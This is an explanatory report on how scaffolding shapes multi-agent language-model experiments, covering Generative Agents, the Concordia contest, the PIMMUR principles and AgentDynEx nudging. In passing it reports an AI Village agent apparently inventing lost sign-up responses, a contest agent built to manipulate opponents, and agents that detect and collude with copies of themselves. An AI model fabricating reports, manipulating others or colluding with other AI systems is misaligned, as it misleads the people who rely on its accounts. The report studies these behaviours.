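# Scaffolding in multi-agent language-model environments: how much structure is enough

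## What a scaffold is and how it can spoil an observation

In research on language-model agents, scaffolding is the text and software that connect a language model to the setting in which it acts. A language model such as Claude or GPT takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself move a piece in a game, send a message to another model or keep a record of what it wrote yesterday, so anyone who wants several models to trade, argue or run a village together has to build a way for them to do so. Researchers run such multi-agent experiments to study how information spreads, how conventions form, whether AI systems cooperate, and what goes wrong when many of them interact. But the scaffolding also shapes what the models do. The agents stall and leave nothing to observe if there is too little of it, and if there is too much, researchers end up watching the models carry out the instructions.

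### The terms

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" do not yet have settled meanings. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, grew out of one contributor's complaint that explanations of the two terms at a machine-learning conference did not agree. The glossary uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, remembered context) and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, executes its tool calls and decides when to stop. It also records a broader usage, in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader sense is more useful for judging an experiment, since a limit on the number of turns can distort a result as easily as a persona can. In this report, a scaffold is therefore everything the experimenter puts between the model and the environment: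 prompts, memory, planning steps, message channels, turn order and interventions. Many papers call this a harness.

The model is the trained language model itself, with nothing built around it. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, acting in an environment. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The environment is the world the agents act in, with its states, permitted actions, rules and payoffs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) draws the same boundary, defining the agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and leaving the environment and the criteria of success outside. Drawing this boundary in practice takes some care. In a fishing game, the rule that the stock doubles every month belongs to the environment, while the sentence that tells the agents about the rule belongs to the scaffold,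 and an experimenter can change either one alone.

Besides their rules, environments differ along five dimensions that *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) takes from the older literature on multi-agent systems: how much an agent can observe of the world and of the other agents, how predictable the world is, how far each state depends on earlier ones, whether change comes in steps or continuously, and how freely agents can alter things. These choices are part of the structure, meaning everything the experimenter fixes in advance in the scaffold and the environment's rules. A testbed is an environment and a scaffold that researchers publish together for studying agents.

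A builder has to design four parts of the scaffold, roughly in this order. The task and its interface determine what an agent has to do and the form in which it observes the world and acts on it. The prompt gives the model its goals, persona and advice. Memory and message channels determine what an agent can remember from earlier steps and learn from other agents. Turn order and authority determine who acts when and who may assign work to whom. None of these parts can be removed entirely. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), even a minimal harness defines a system prompt, the available actions, how observations are encoded, what stays in the model's context and when to stop.

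### Why the outcome does not reveal the model's share

Take any outcome Y that an experimenter might record, such as the share of rounds in which the agents cooperate. It depends on all three components:

Y = f(model, scaffold, environment)

The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed an earlier version of this formula in 1936, B = f(P, E), in which behaviour is a function of the person and the environment. *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025) applies his equation to language agents. For these agents, the "person" consists of the model, which a company trained, and the persona and memory, which an experimenter created.

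The scaffold acts at every step of a run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The scaffold takes the current state (the history so far and any stored memory) and composes from it the text for the model to read. The model responds with an action. The scaffold interprets the response, passes it to the environment, filters what comes back and updates the state. The model therefore reads only what the scaffold selects from the state, and it carries nothing from one step to the next unless the scaffold puts it back into the text. In a group, other agents' messages also reach the model through the scaffold.

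Suppose that ten agents share a stock of fish and never exhaust it. They could have learned restraint in training, but a line in the prompt about sustainability, a channel that lets them agree on quotas, or payoffs that make restraint profitable could also explain the result. The observed behavior, Y, is the same in all these cases, so an observer who has only Y cannot tell them apart.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which every move requires reasoning about what the partner believes, the best language-model agent in one benchmark ran on GPT-4-turbo and reached about half the maximum score. Van Duijn and colleagues report that this agent used added steps for reasoning about the partner and verifying its moves. Without those steps, the scores of strong models collapsed almost entirely. An observer would have judged GPT-4-turbo skilled or unskilled depending on which result they saw.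 The model is old by now, but the inference does not depend on its strength.

Questioning the bare model may not avoid the problem, because its answers may not show how the agent will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption that they do "scaffold-generalization". For it to hold, behaviour would have to stay the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and the inputs alone differ greatly in scale and complexity once a scaffold supplies them. The paper describes its case as preliminary, but the burden of proof surely lies with whoever infers the agent's behaviour from the model's answers.

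The model's share can also vary with the scaffold. Suppose agents built on model A cooperate in 80% of rounds under one scaffold and 40% under another, while agents built on model B cooperate in 50% and 60%. Model A is more cooperative under the first scaffold and model B under the second, but the averages (60% and 55%) hide this reversal. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the variance in agents' scores into parts due to the model, the harness and their interaction. They expect, for example, that a harness which makes the model verify its own work will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Researchers can measure these parts with experiments that vary both the model and the harness, but not from a single score under a single scaffold.

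Attribution is even harder with groups of agents. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when several agents do better than one, the cause may be the collaboration, the coordination protocol (the rule for who acts when, who assigns work and who sees whose output), the prompts that describe the roles, or just the extra computation that several agents use. Small variations in one agent's output also spread to the others, so Y varies from run to run even when nobody has changed anything.

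### Too little structure and too much

Agents with too little structure wait, loop or drift off task. Camel is an early framework in which two models prompt each other through a task with little user input. La Malfa and colleagues report that its agents accidentally swapped roles, issued repeated or useless instructions and got stuck in endless exchanges of messages. They blame the reliance on free text for coordination, though weaker models may also have contributed. An experimenter studying negotiation would have learned nothing about it from such a run.

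Agents can drift from their goal while appearing to work hard on it. In the AI Village, where language-model agents pursue open-ended goals together, the agents set out to organise a real event. According to AI Digest's log, they were still busy with venues on day 70, when a human, Adam, told them to pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. They chose Dolores Park. The next day they produced several sign-up forms, none of which worked for the public. On day 73, Adam told them that the lost responses they were worrying about had never existed. One agent had probably made them up, and all of them had then stored the story in memory. Some of this was incompetence with web links, which more structure might not have fixed. The episode also illustrates how helping agents can spoil an observation, since after day 70 their choice of a park over an indoor venue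 reflected Adam's preference rather than their own.

Too much structure causes the opposite failure, in which the result restates the instructions. If the prompt describes each agent as generous and tells it to help its neighbours, and the agents then do so, the experimenter has learned that the model follows instructions. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that mutual aid developed spontaneously. La Malfa and colleagues argue that most current frameworks work this way, with prompts scripting the roles, orchestrators and workflows directing the behaviour, and the interaction arising as a by-product of the initial instructions.

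Whether scripted roles are appropriate depends on the claim being tested. An engineer testing whether a team of planner, coder and tester writes better software than another team has good reason to assign the roles, because the test compares them. The same prompt provides too much structure if the claim is that a division of labour arose by itself.

### Generative Agents and the Valentine's Day party

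Much of the later work goes back to one testbed, which avoided the first failure and largely avoided the second. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 into Smallville, a simulated town with houses, a café, a bar, shops and a college. The experimenters wrote one paragraph about each agent's occupation and relationships, and the program stored each phrase as an initial memory.

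GPT-3.5 could not hold an agent's whole history in its context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so the scaffold used a loop of memory, reflection and planning. Everything an agent perceived or did went into a memory stream, a dated list of sentences. Before each decision, the program scored the memories on how recently the agent had last retrieved them (with a decay factor of 0.995 per hour of game time), how important they were (rated by the model from 1 to 10), and how closely their text matched the present situation. It scaled each score to lie between 0 and 1, added the three with equal weight and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events summed to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program triggered a reflection. The model wrote questions about the latest 100 records and drew general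 conclusions from the relevant memories, and the program added these conclusions to the stream. The model used the memories and conclusions to outline the agent's day, then divided the outline into smaller actions, which the agent revised as things happened.

The idea of a party came from the initial memory the experimenters gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, and not from that loop. Isabella works at the café and started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there from five to seven. The experimenters also wrote in the description of another agent, Maria, that she had a crush on a third, Klaus. They left open whom Isabella would invite, whether anyone would pass the news on and who would come.

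Over two days of game time, news of the party spread from Isabella alone to 13 of the 25 agents, and news of another agent's candidacy for mayor spread from one agent to eight. Park and colleagues established this by interviewing every agent and, for each "yes", finding the conversation in the memory stream where the agent had learned the news. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the café. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments (a painter was busy with a coming show), and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

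The poor attendance is to my mind the best evidence in the study that the prompts had not fixed the outcome.

A script would have brought all twelve. Maria's part is weaker evidence. She did invite Klaus, and he came, but the experimenters had written her crush on him, and an invitation follows easily from a crush. The paper's abstract attributes the whole episode, including the agents' dates with each other, to a single idea from the user, while the body mentions both the party plan and the crush.

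The environment and the model also contributed. Isabella works in a café, so guests came to her. GPT-3.5 had been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning), and Park and colleagues suspected that this made the agents too cooperative. When other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to the party, Isabella rarely refused, although neither suited her character. This cooperativeness probably helped news of the party spread.

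The study included an ablation, which measures what changes when a component is removed. One hundred evaluators ranked the agents' interview answers by believability. The full scaffold was rated 29.89, the version without reflection 26.88, the version without reflection or planning 25.64, and the version without reflection, planning or memory 21.21. Crowdworkers who wrote answers in character were rated 22.95, above that last version. These ratings concern only single agents' answers. The two-day run used only the full scaffold, so we can't tell from this study whether the party would still have happened without, for example, reflection.

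### Emergent behaviour and the model's reading

Emergent behaviour is a group pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and was not written into the structure. Park and colleagues claim that the spread of news, the new acquaintances and the party were emergent. Van Duijn and colleagues are a little more reserved, calling the simulation "largely unscripted, but not fully". They treat the difference between scripted and open-ended studies as one of degree, because every open-ended simulation contains choices that seed its outcome.

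Two obstacles make it hard to settle the matter by stripping the scaffold down until no instruction could account for the pattern. La Malfa and colleagues raise the first, which is that loose prompts and undefined interaction make real coordination hard to distinguish from coincidence. They add that most claims of emergence describe behavior without measuring it. The second obstacle is pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of human writing.

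Older simulations did not have this trouble. In the naming game that Luc Steels devised in 1995, simple agents arrived at a shared vocabulary through exchanges in pairs. Their rules were hand-coded, so anyone could read them and confirm that they did not contain the vocabulary. A language model cannot be checked this way, and its training data includes text about villages, elections and Valentine's Day. Small traces of this prior knowledge appeared in Smallville, where one agent described her neighbour, who was named Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. An experimenter can remove information from the scaffold, but the model keeps what it learned in training. A model may even recognise a well-known experiment from its prompt and reproduce the published result.

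Project Sid placed up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. They took up trades as farmers, miners and guards, followed collective rules such as taxation, and spread religious ideas between settlements. Nobody had scripted these interactions, but van Duijn and colleagues observe that such roles and behaviours are abundant in the training data, so the agents may have reproduced a kind of society described there. They do not settle how far such simulations are open-ended, if at all, given the influence of prompts and scaffolding, or which elements of a pattern come from interaction and which from pretraining.

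When researchers repeated the naming game with language models, the populations settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases, even where the individual agents had appeared unbiased. Such a bias is harder to attribute to retrieval than a village with farmers and guards, which makes it a better candidate for emergence, provided the test of individual agents was sensitive enough to detect the bias in them.

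## Deciding what the testbed is meant to show

How much structure an experiment can have depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Suppose the prompt advises the ten agents that share a stock of fish to agree on a quota before anyone fishes. The advice does little harm if the researcher wants to know whether they can manage a shared stock at all, because they still have to settle the quota and keep to it. It ruins a study of whether they show restraint when left to themselves. In a simulation of a real fishing village, the advice belongs in the prompt only if the villagers receive such advice. An engineer who needs software agents to ration a real resource can include any advice that works.

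The example covers four purposes: measuring capability (what agents can do when someone helps them do their best), measuring propensity (what they tend to do when nobody pushes them), simulating people, and engineering a team that works. In the table, "neutral" means that a part of the structure does not favour the outcome the study reports.

| Purpose | Claim | What may be strong | What must stay neutral |
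|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | These agents can do X | Prompts, advice, memory, planning steps, payoffs that reward X | Scoring, choice of partners, test scenarios, budget of model calls |
| Measuring propensity | These agents do X unprompted | Explanation of the rules, interface, record of past events | Goals, personas, advice, names of the actions, payoffs that leave only one sensible choice |
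| Simulating people | People would do X under condition C | Circumstances taken from evidence about those people, and condition C itself | Anything that prescribes the response to C |
| Engineering a team | This team does the job | Roles, workflow, authority, human help | The test of success and the resources given to rival designs |

### Two published divisions

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulation studies, distinguishes four objectives. Researchers may ask whether human social behaviour arises spontaneously among language models, which is a question about the models. They may use models as stand-ins for humans, to learn whether some factor elicits a behaviour in people. They may prompt a society of agents to show a chosen behaviour, in which case it doesn't matter whether the behaviour would have arisen by itself. Or they may describe how a society of AI agents behaves,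 whether or not it resembles a human one. The paper aims its requirements at the first two objectives, where studies make claims about human society.

Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) build Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for worlds in which language-model agents act through text. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, they divide the field by what users want, using categories borrowed from a theory of tabletop role-playing games. Evaluationists want to know which AI systems perform better, and need standard scenarios and clear scores. Dramatists want a good story. Simulationists want a model of real social processes, for research or forecasting.

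Both divisions separate the simulation of people from other uses, and both make the design depend on the purpose. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that no single scenario can serve all three uses equally well. If the game master, which decides the outcome of each action, bends events to suit the plot, a simulationist can no longer trust the world to be physically consistent. Their simulationist may also want complex patterns that nobody explicitly programmed, which is close to what *The PIMMUR Principles* requires.

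The PIMMUR and Concordia schemes differ in how they treat capability and propensity. None of the PIMMUR objectives includes measuring how well agents can perform. Concordia's categories have no separate place for propensity, because the evaluationist ranks systems as better or worse, and a tendency to form alliances, for example, is neither. Concordia's dramatist has no close counterpart in the PIMMUR scheme, though engineering a chosen behaviour comes nearest. A dramatist may tell the villain what happens in the third act, since steering a character is not a flaw in drama.

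It is better to judge a result by the claim it is meant to support than by the user's motive. An evaluator could run the same bargaining scenario twice, first to find out how good a deal the agents can get, and then to find out whether they lie to get it. Advice on bargaining tactics would be harmless in the first study, but in the second it could determine whether the agents lie.

### Measuring what agents can do: the Concordia contest

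A capability test may give the agents as much help as possible, since the claim is only that they can do something with that help. Success is good evidence for this claim, but failure is weaker evidence against it because the agents might have succeeded with a better scaffold.

The 2024 Concordia contest shows what such a test can establish. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 participants made 878 submission attempts and that 25 teams entered a final agent. The contest used five kinds of environment: merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub without knowing which ones had closed, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

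The organisers designed these environments to elicit cooperation. By the paper's definition, an agent does well in such a scenario if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain, and the organisers told entrants how they would measure this. Such payoffs are a strong form of structure, and they suit a capability test because an agent that fails to cooperate loses points, so the failure looks like a lack of skill. For the same reason, the contest cannot show how often the agents would cooperate if cheating earned more points. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners, but these checked that agents could adapt when cooperation was impossible.

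All entrants used the same model. They submitted only scaffolding, and the organisers ran it on Gemma 2, a Google model whose 9 billion parameters made it small even in 2024. The paper writes an agent's behaviour as

π = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffolding function that the entrant wrote, and LLM is the shared model, which f may call more than once. The rules also capped the number of calls per step. With the model and the budget fixed, entries differed only in f, so the contest compared scaffolds.

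A survey taken after the contest complicates this slightly. Entrants complained that "mid-contest changes to the evaluation model" had upset their baselines. Smith and colleagues do not explain the changes, but they state that all the results they report come from a single model, so the changes probably disrupted development more than the final ranking.

The results therefore can't show whether Gemma cooperates more or less readily than another model would. Even the ranking of scaffolds might change with a different model, since scaffolds partly make up for weaknesses that a stronger model may not have. The ranking may also partly reflect the builders' programming skill. Among the teams that answered the survey (20 at most), those who rated their own programming skill higher tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between self-rated skill and rank, where rank 1 is best. Teams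 that rated themselves higher in game theory did not tend to finish higher.

The organisers mainly wanted to test generalisation. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 14 unseen ones. In resident mode, copies of the entry formed the majority and met a few background agents that the organisers had written. In visitor mode, the background agents formed the majority. The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several entrants reported markedly higher scores on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues concede that the results may reflect overfitting to those scenarios more than a limit on what language models can do.

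Changing the partners also changed the ranking, so a claim about how well an agent can cooperate has to specify its partners. MegaMind, an entry that picks one of several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, led the evaluation phase with an Elo rating (computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of 1588. When the five leading entries and the baseline then played one another, the agent that had been fourth won, and MegaMind came last with 1433, below the baseline. Three other ranking methods gave the same top three as Elo but placed MegaMind fourth of the six, so the size of its fall depends on the method.

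Smith and colleagues also looked for the skills that agents lacked. Before the contest, they had tagged each environment with the abilities they expected it to require. The average agent's expected score fell by ten to twenty percentage points with each of the tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. I would not rely heavily on the separate figures, because every environment except the haggling one carried the persuasion tag. This makes difficulty with persuasion hard to separate from whatever else made the other four environments harder than haggling.

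Heavy scaffolding makes it harder to attribute an agent's performance to the model alone. One entry chose its moves with the help of a utility function written in Python. If that agent calculates well, its success doesn't necessarily show that Gemma can do the same without the function.

### Measuring what agents tend to do

The contest would have been a poor way to study propensity. One team gave its agent an "empathy module" to make it consider benefits to others. Another built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering their stated plans. Both teams were writing for the same model, so any difference in kindness between the two agents would have come from the teams.

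A propensity study therefore has to keep the goals, personas and advice neutral towards the behaviour it reports. The action names should be neutral too, since a label like "betray" implies that the action is wrong. The payoffs should make at least two options reasonable to choose. Otherwise, the study measures whether the agent can find the better option.

Structure that helps the agents understand the situation but leaves the choice to them can be as strong as the builder likes, and a study of propensity needs a good deal of it. If an agent takes too many fish because it has misread the rule for how the stock regrows, the experimenter would mistake confusion for greed. A full explanation of the rules, an interface that rejects malformed moves, and an accurate record of past rounds all help to prevent this mistake without favouring restraint or excess.

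*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that ask whether a machine collective shows some behaviour, if the collective need not mirror any human group. This is reasonable for some requirements, since a study of AI agents as such doesn't need human data for comparison or personas with varied backgrounds. But the exemption shouldn't cover the requirement to avoid steering the agents. If researchers claim that their agents formed a cartel spontaneously, a prompt that told the agents to collude undermines the claim, whether or not anyone compares the agents with human traders.

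The choice of default prompt also depends on the testbed's purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* argues that simulations of people should move beyond settings such as "a helpful assistant", since people are not assistants. But someone studying how commercial assistants behave with one another may have good reason to keep that line, because it is part of the agents under study.

### Simulating people

When agents stand in for people, the builder has to give them some human characteristics, and researchers disagree about which ones and how many. *The PIMMUR Principles* calls for minimal control. The prompt should supply the essential context and the available actions, without cues about how to behave. The paper also calls for diverse profiles, because copies of one model may reach a consensus that reflects the model's bias. These two recommendations are in tension, since every trait in a profile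 is also a cue.

In the paper, whether a design choice counts as steering depends on the research question. Its example is the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Making most of the agents highly selfish is steering if the study is about how people in general behave in the game, but it breaks no rule if the study is about how selfish people behave, because the persona is then the subject of the study. Likewise, agents in a study of anchoring bias (the pull of an initial number on later estimates) have to see an anchor, but telling them to pay attention to it would be steering.

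The qualification is right, but it requires an outcome that the prompt didn't already determine. When agents described as selfish pay little into the pot, the result only confirms the description. Researchers could still learn something from behavior the prompt left open, such as whether the agents pay more once others can punish them.

Other researchers focus on the individual agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues want psychologically plausible actors that behave according to their identity and experience, with no numerical reward to maximise. A stronger version of this approach holds that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic collective behaviour on their own, so modelling the environment is secondary. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, attribute this view to Anthis and colleagues' 2025 position paper on language-model simulations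 and reject it.

Li and Tao mainly argue that much of social life does not happen through conversation. The same population can behave quite differently under another voting rule, moderation policy or recommendation algorithm, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a platform wants to know what would happen if it slowed the spread of false stories. In a simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages, there is nothing to slow, so the experimenter can only describe the policy in the prompt and observe how agents respond to the description.

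They also separate whether information exists from whether agents know about it. An experimenter who announces a new regulation in every agent's prompt has already decided that everyone knows about it. If Park and colleagues had announced the Valentine's Day party this way, they could not have measured how the news spread.

Li and Tao therefore ask builders to specify each step of the simulation separately. A visibility rule determines what each agent observes, and a scheduler determines who may act. Each active agent then draws an action from a distribution

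a ~ P(· | o, m; ℓ)

where o is its observation, m its mental state (memory, beliefs and preferences), and ℓ the model together with its prompt and tools. The agents' mental states change, and a transition rule updates the environment and the network of contacts. A better persona improves only the agent's part in this. It cannot repair an unrealistic rule about who sees what.

Having so many explicit rules may bring back the rigid models that language-model agents were supposed to replace. Li and Tao accept that agents can end up as "narrative wrappers" around dynamics that someone fixed in advance. But they argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into the prompts and the order of turns, where they are harder to inspect. That seems correct, and it is a reason not to read "minimal control" as "write as little as possible".

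Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, doubt that more realism helps at all. They start from the Bass model of how innovations spread. If F(t) is the share of people who have adopted a product by time t, the share who adopt it next is

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] · [1 − F(t)]

where p stands for advertising and other outside influence, and q for word of mouth. With p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and a fifth of the population already on board, 3.2% adopt in the next step. Doubling q raises this to 5.6%. Anyone can see what word of mouth contributes.

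Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the model with 100 language-model agents, among them Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. The two talk once per simulated year. Without instructions they may chat about the weather, so the modeller tells them to evaluate the product within ten rounds of conversation, which begins to script them. The modeller could also give them criteria for the decision, such as a price limit and the number of friends who have adopted, but then the conversations are unnecessary and the model is a set of rules again. Without criteria, the run produces a huge amount of text and a curve that no parameter explains. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are poorly suited to explaining social mechanisms but well suited to training, role play and other uses where the conversation itself matters.

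This thought experiment overstates how helpless the modeller is. The modeller can still change the price, the reach of the advertising or who talks to whom, and run the simulation again. Li and Tao want to make these options explicit. But the example does expose a problem with personas. Describing Stony as a cautious traditionalist already implies that Stony will adopt late. If the modeller also decides how many Stonys there are, an S-shaped adoption curve partly restates what the modeller put in. A persona built from age, income and trade would leave the time of adoption open.

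So the builder of a human simulation should specify the agents' circumstances in detail but say little about how they respond. How much of the environment to model depends on the study's claim. Good personas are probably enough to study how voters with given backgrounds answer a survey question, but a study of what a new voting rule would do to an election also has to model the environment, because the rule acts through it.

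### Engineering a team that works

An engineer may fix everything in the scaffold: who plans, who checks, who may overrule whom, and when a human steps in. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats spontaneity as irrelevant to this kind of work. The results must still come from a fair test, and the contest is a useful model. Its organisers held back some scenarios from the entrants, ran every entry on the same model and limited the number of calls. An engineer who tunes a team on ten tasks and reports its success on the same ten risks the overfitting that Smith and colleagues suspected in the contest's entries. The extra computation a team uses does not matter to a customer who only wants the job done and will pay for it, but it does matter if the engineer claims that the improvement came from dividing the work.

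Two entries to the contest show that a feature can suit one purpose and not another. Secret Aigent could detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found potential colluders among the other players. Recognising teammates is sensible in an engineered team, but in a test of cooperation with strangers it can help an agent score well in resident mode, where most of the other players are copies, without making it any better at cooperating with strangers. Even so, Secret Aigent finished only 20th and Sherlock 23rd out of 26.

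## Giving agents enough structure to interact

Agents in a testbed often fail to reach the situation a researcher wants to study. Ma, Sahni and colleagues, in *AgentDynEx* (version of July 2026), counted how often this happens in GPTeam, an open-source framework whose agents move between rooms, talk to others in the same room, remember what they observe and revise their plans. Two experts in such simulations set up four scenarios: college students facing a new policy on late homework, employees competing for a promotion, high-school students looking for prom dates, and friends planning a surprise party. Each scenario had three to seven agents and ran seven times, for up to 25 minutes. The researchers had checked that every setup could succeed at least once.

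Only six of the 28 runs reached their planned end without a logical flaw or an impossible action. In two of the classroom runs, the professor never announced the due dates, and the students spent the rest of the simulation waiting. In four of the promotion runs, the employees finished their tasks but the manager never promoted anyone. The friends usually kept planning the party until time ran out. Some students accepted a prom date, forgot about it and accepted another.

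In several of these stalls, all the other agents depend on one agent's announcement, and nothing in the scaffold ensures that the agent makes it. They probably keep waiting because, when no one speaks, each agent reads nearly the same text at every step and so has no new reason to act.

Sixteen of the 28 runs contained what Ma and colleagues call notable dynamics, meaning actions that fit an agent's personality and goals but that its directives did not mention. One employee secretly competed with the colleagues he was encouraging, and some students helped their friends find dates. Notable dynamics appeared in four runs that finished and in 12 of the 22 that failed, so the counts don't support Ma and colleagues' inference that the mechanics have to work before such dynamics can emerge. In the failed runs, however, the behaviour was often irrelevant to the question. One class planned a vacation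 instead of finishing school, and one group of party planners spent the rest of the run discussing a bird.

### Milestones, checks and nudges

Ma and colleagues built AgentDynEx to prevent such failures. Before a run, the user describes the agents, actions, locations and stop condition, as GPTeam already requires, and then adds milestones and failure conditions. Milestones are events that a useful run should reach, such as the professor assigning the first, second and third homework. Failure conditions are foreseeable ways the run could go wrong, such as students trying to hand in work through an online portal that doesn't exist.

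During the run, a separate model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reads the logs and compares events with the milestones and failure conditions every 60 seconds. If it finds a problem, it proposes a nudge, a small intervention meant to restart stalled interaction without determining the outcome. A nudge can only move an agent to another room or make an agent say something, and the model has to pick the least disruptive one that would solve the problem.

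The program then writes the move or utterance to the database where GPTeam records events. Agents in the same room observe it like any other event, store it in memory and decide how to respond. The students therefore observe the professor's reminder but are not instructed to obey it. The professor has less freedom than the students, because the program has chosen the professor's words.

A human operator can also nudge the agents. After a run, the system can review the logs together with the setup and rewrite the setup for the next attempt. Ma and colleagues call this step holistic reflection.

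They tested these parts on seven new scenarios, from a debate competition to roommates dividing chores. Each scenario had five milestones and ran once under each of six conditions, for a total of 42 runs. The table gives the mean number of milestones completed. Its last two columns show how many of the completed milestones contained at least one notable dynamic.

| Nudging | Milestones, original setup | Milestones, revised setup | Notable dynamics, original setup | Notable dynamics, revised setup |
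|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 1.14 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Automatic | 2.43 | 2.71 | 11 of 17 | 13 of 19 |
| Manual | 3.00 | 4.86 | 14 of 21 | 22 of 34 |

Without nudging, no run got beyond the second milestone. Revising the setup helped little by itself, but with a human operator as well, six of the seven scenarios reached the end. Ma and colleagues explain that the automatic check reacts only when something has clearly gone wrong, while a person notices slow drift. In one scenario, when friends planning a trip were discussing their budget, the automatic system kept pushing them to choose a destination because that milestone came first. The human operator let them settle the budget and return to the destination later.

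These results show that nudging repairs stalled runs, but not that the repaired runs are more realistic, because the nudges push agents toward the same milestones used to score the runs. The agents ran on GPT-4, and current models may stall less.

### Whether emergent behaviour survives the nudges

Ma and colleagues also claim that nudging leaves the notable dynamics intact. The share of milestones containing one ranges from 60% to 68% in the table, and the differences are not statistically significant. But the sample is too small to show that the shares are equal. With the original setup, the runs without nudging completed only five milestones in total, three of which contained a notable dynamic. Even if the milestones were independent, a 95% confidence interval around that share would run from about 15% to 95%. Nudging could have suppressed a good deal of unscripted behaviour without the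 test detecting it.

The measure also leaves out the behaviour most relevant to the comparison. It counts dynamics only within completed milestones, so a run that stalled before completing its first milestone contributes nothing, whatever its agents did. This is why two of the seven runs without nudging scored zero out of zero. Each milestone is scored only yes or no, so a run in which one student made an excuse counts as much as a run full of alliances and betrayals.

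Three of the authors did the scoring. They argue that outsiders lack the expertise and that most cases were clear-cut, but they don't describe any attempt to hide from the scorers which runs had received nudges. Some judgements may have been less clear-cut. In the preliminary study, for example, handing in homework late with an excuse counted as a notable dynamic. The paper prints a simplified sample configuration (not one used in the study) that tells students to inform the professor if they submit late and describes one student as unwilling to overwork to meet deadlines. If the real configurations were similar, the late homework was predictable.

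The evaluation shows that unscripted behaviour can occur in nudged runs, since 60 of the 91 milestones completed in those runs included some. To test the stronger claim directly, researchers could copy a run when it stalls, give each copy a different nudge and compare the outcomes.

### When a nudge becomes a steering instruction

A steering instruction is a prompt line that tells agents to show the behaviour or disposition that the study then reports. A nudge arrives as an event rather than in the prompt, but a line scripted for the professor can have the same effect. In one of the paper's examples, the professor tells students to submit their homework by saying aloud that they are submitting it. This supplies a missing fact about how the simulated classroom works, and it is harmless in most studies. In another, the professor says that the homework is due soon and asks students to submit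 it as soon as possible. This would do little harm in a study of cheating, but in a study of how students respond to a late-work policy, it pushes them towards the outcome being studied.

Moving an agent can be just as intrusive. If "the guests arrive at the café" had been a milestone for the Valentine's Day party in Smallville, an automatic system could have moved the absent guests there. Researchers could then no longer have used attendance to judge whether the prompts had left the outcome open.

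The choice of milestones therefore limits what the study can discover. Ma and colleagues suggest dating, proposal and marriage as milestones in a simulation of a married couple, and point out that agents can reach them in many ways. These milestones suit a study of how couples get married, but not one of whether they marry, because the system would treat a run in which the couple separates as needing repair.

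Ma and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They write that a human operator acts with intent and can easily push towards a chosen outcome, whereas the automatic system has too few moves to dictate one. The highest-scoring condition, manual nudging after a revised setup, therefore also gave an operator the most room to shape events. They report that none of the automatic system's 17 nudges in a separate case study changed where a simulation ended up. They judged this rather than measured it, because nobody reran those simulations without the nudges.

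Revising the setup between runs can also steer a simulation. In the case study, five graduate students with teaching experience simulated situations they knew from the classroom. One participant simulated a frustrated student confronting a teaching assistant and found the student far too aggressive. The participant then reduced the aggression in the configuration, added the training that teaching assistants receive, and ran the simulation again. This time, the participant found the assistant's responses more professional and the student's behaviour more realistic. The revised simulation may be a better exercise for training teaching assistants, but it provides little evidence of how an assistant would behave without those instructions.

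A builder who uses nudges should log each one and decide in advance which behaviours nudges may not influence. If most runs need the same nudge, it is better to make it a fixed event. For example, if the system prompts a professor to announce the homework only when students are idle, the idle classes get extra help. Having the professor always announce it at minute two gives every run the same start.

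### Scripting the events and leaving the responses open

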